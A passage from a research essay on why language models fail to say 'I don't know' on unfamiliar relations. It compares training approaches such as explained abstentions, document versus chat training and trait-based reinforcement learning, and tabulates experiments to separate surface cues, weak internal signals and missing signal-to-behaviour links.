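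"Say so when you don't know" is also a principle, and a model can probably learn it from documents as readily as any other. But documents don't show whether the model has stored the name of a particular company's chief executive, so it has to rely on its internal signal for that. Teaching the principle might therefore connect the signal to the model's answers where that link is missing, or raise the confidence threshold for answering, without improving the signal itself. The signal is weak for confident errors about familiar people, so even a model that had fully learned why honesty matters could make only modest progress on them.

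Including reasons for abstaining in the training data could even do harm if the reasons are false, as many of those that models gave Ling and colleagues probably were. A refusal-tuning set with explanations such as "I have heard of this company but never learned who runs it" would need labels showing that they are true of the model being trained. Otherwise it would teach the model to make up reasons for its ignorance, which is a kind of hallucination.

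Kutasov and colleagues taught models the contents of the constitution through either documents or chat replies with the same information. All the document versions did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination about the constitution. The researchers suspect that when the assistant in the chat replies states facts the model hasn't yet learned, the model may learn to make things up as well as learning the facts. This agrees with the experiments by Gekhman, Kang and their colleagues, and it suggests that developers should add new knowledge through documents if they want models to keep abstaining.

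Training on broad traits might also help abstention carry over to new kinds of questions. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness about the model's own thinking. GPT-OSS-20B also improved in new domains and on other alignment benchmarks. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve. Measuring the refusal gap on unknown questions before and after such training would show whether the improvement extends to abstention.

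A direct comparison would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train two models on the same unknown questions and the same ordinary answers, one with plain abstentions and the other with abstentions that correctly explain what is missing. If explanations help in the way that ethical reasoning did, the second model should have a larger refusal gap on held-out relations, not just a higher rate of abstention.

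### Telling the explanations apart

A surface cue, an uneven signal and a missing connection can all produce the same small refusal gap when abstention fails on a new relation, but each leads to a different prediction about what happens next.

| Test | If the model relies on a surface cue | If the internal signal is uneven | If the connection to behaviour is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the questions but remove the instruction, option or phrasing used in training | The gap shrinks on trained relations too | The gap on each relation changes little | The gap on trained relations changes little |
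| Measure the signal separately on each held-out relation | Its strength doesn't predict the gap | It is weak where the gap is small | It is strong even where the gap is small |
| Strengthen the signal inside the model | Abstention hardly changes on any relation | Abstention rises on trained and held-out relations | Abstention rises on trained relations only |
| Add a few abstentions from the new relation to the training data | The gain disappears when the wording changes | The gap stays below the limit set by the signal | The gap grows quickly |

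The most useful plot would show each held-out relation's refusal gap against the largest gap its signal allows. If the signal is the problem, the points should lie close to that limit. Points far below it would mean the model isn't using information it has. Setting a separate threshold for each relation would then show how much of the shortfall comes from bad thresholds.

Each of these tests can mislead. A classifier trained on a held-out relation may pick up information that the model cannot use, so researchers should train it on the original relations and then apply it to the new ones. Strengthening a signal can trigger refusals simply because the change is large, as when Ferrando and colleagues added vectors twice the size of the model's own. Small adjustments, compared with random ones of the same size, would be more convincing. A model may also have learned to use its signal only when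 given a certain instruction. Removing that instruction will then make a missing connection between the signal and refusal look like reliance on a surface cue. Strengthening the signal with and without the instruction could distinguish the two.

More than one explanation can also be true of the same model. For the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to familiar associations, the signal was weak, and the tuned model failed to use even that.

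The Dalete Systems example can't show why a model abstains, because the company's name is unfamiliar to every model. A correct "I don't know" could come from detecting that it lacks the chief executive's name or from following a rule about unfamiliar names. A better test would use real companies that the model can answer many other questions about, and compare those whose chief executive it can name with those whose chief executive it can't.
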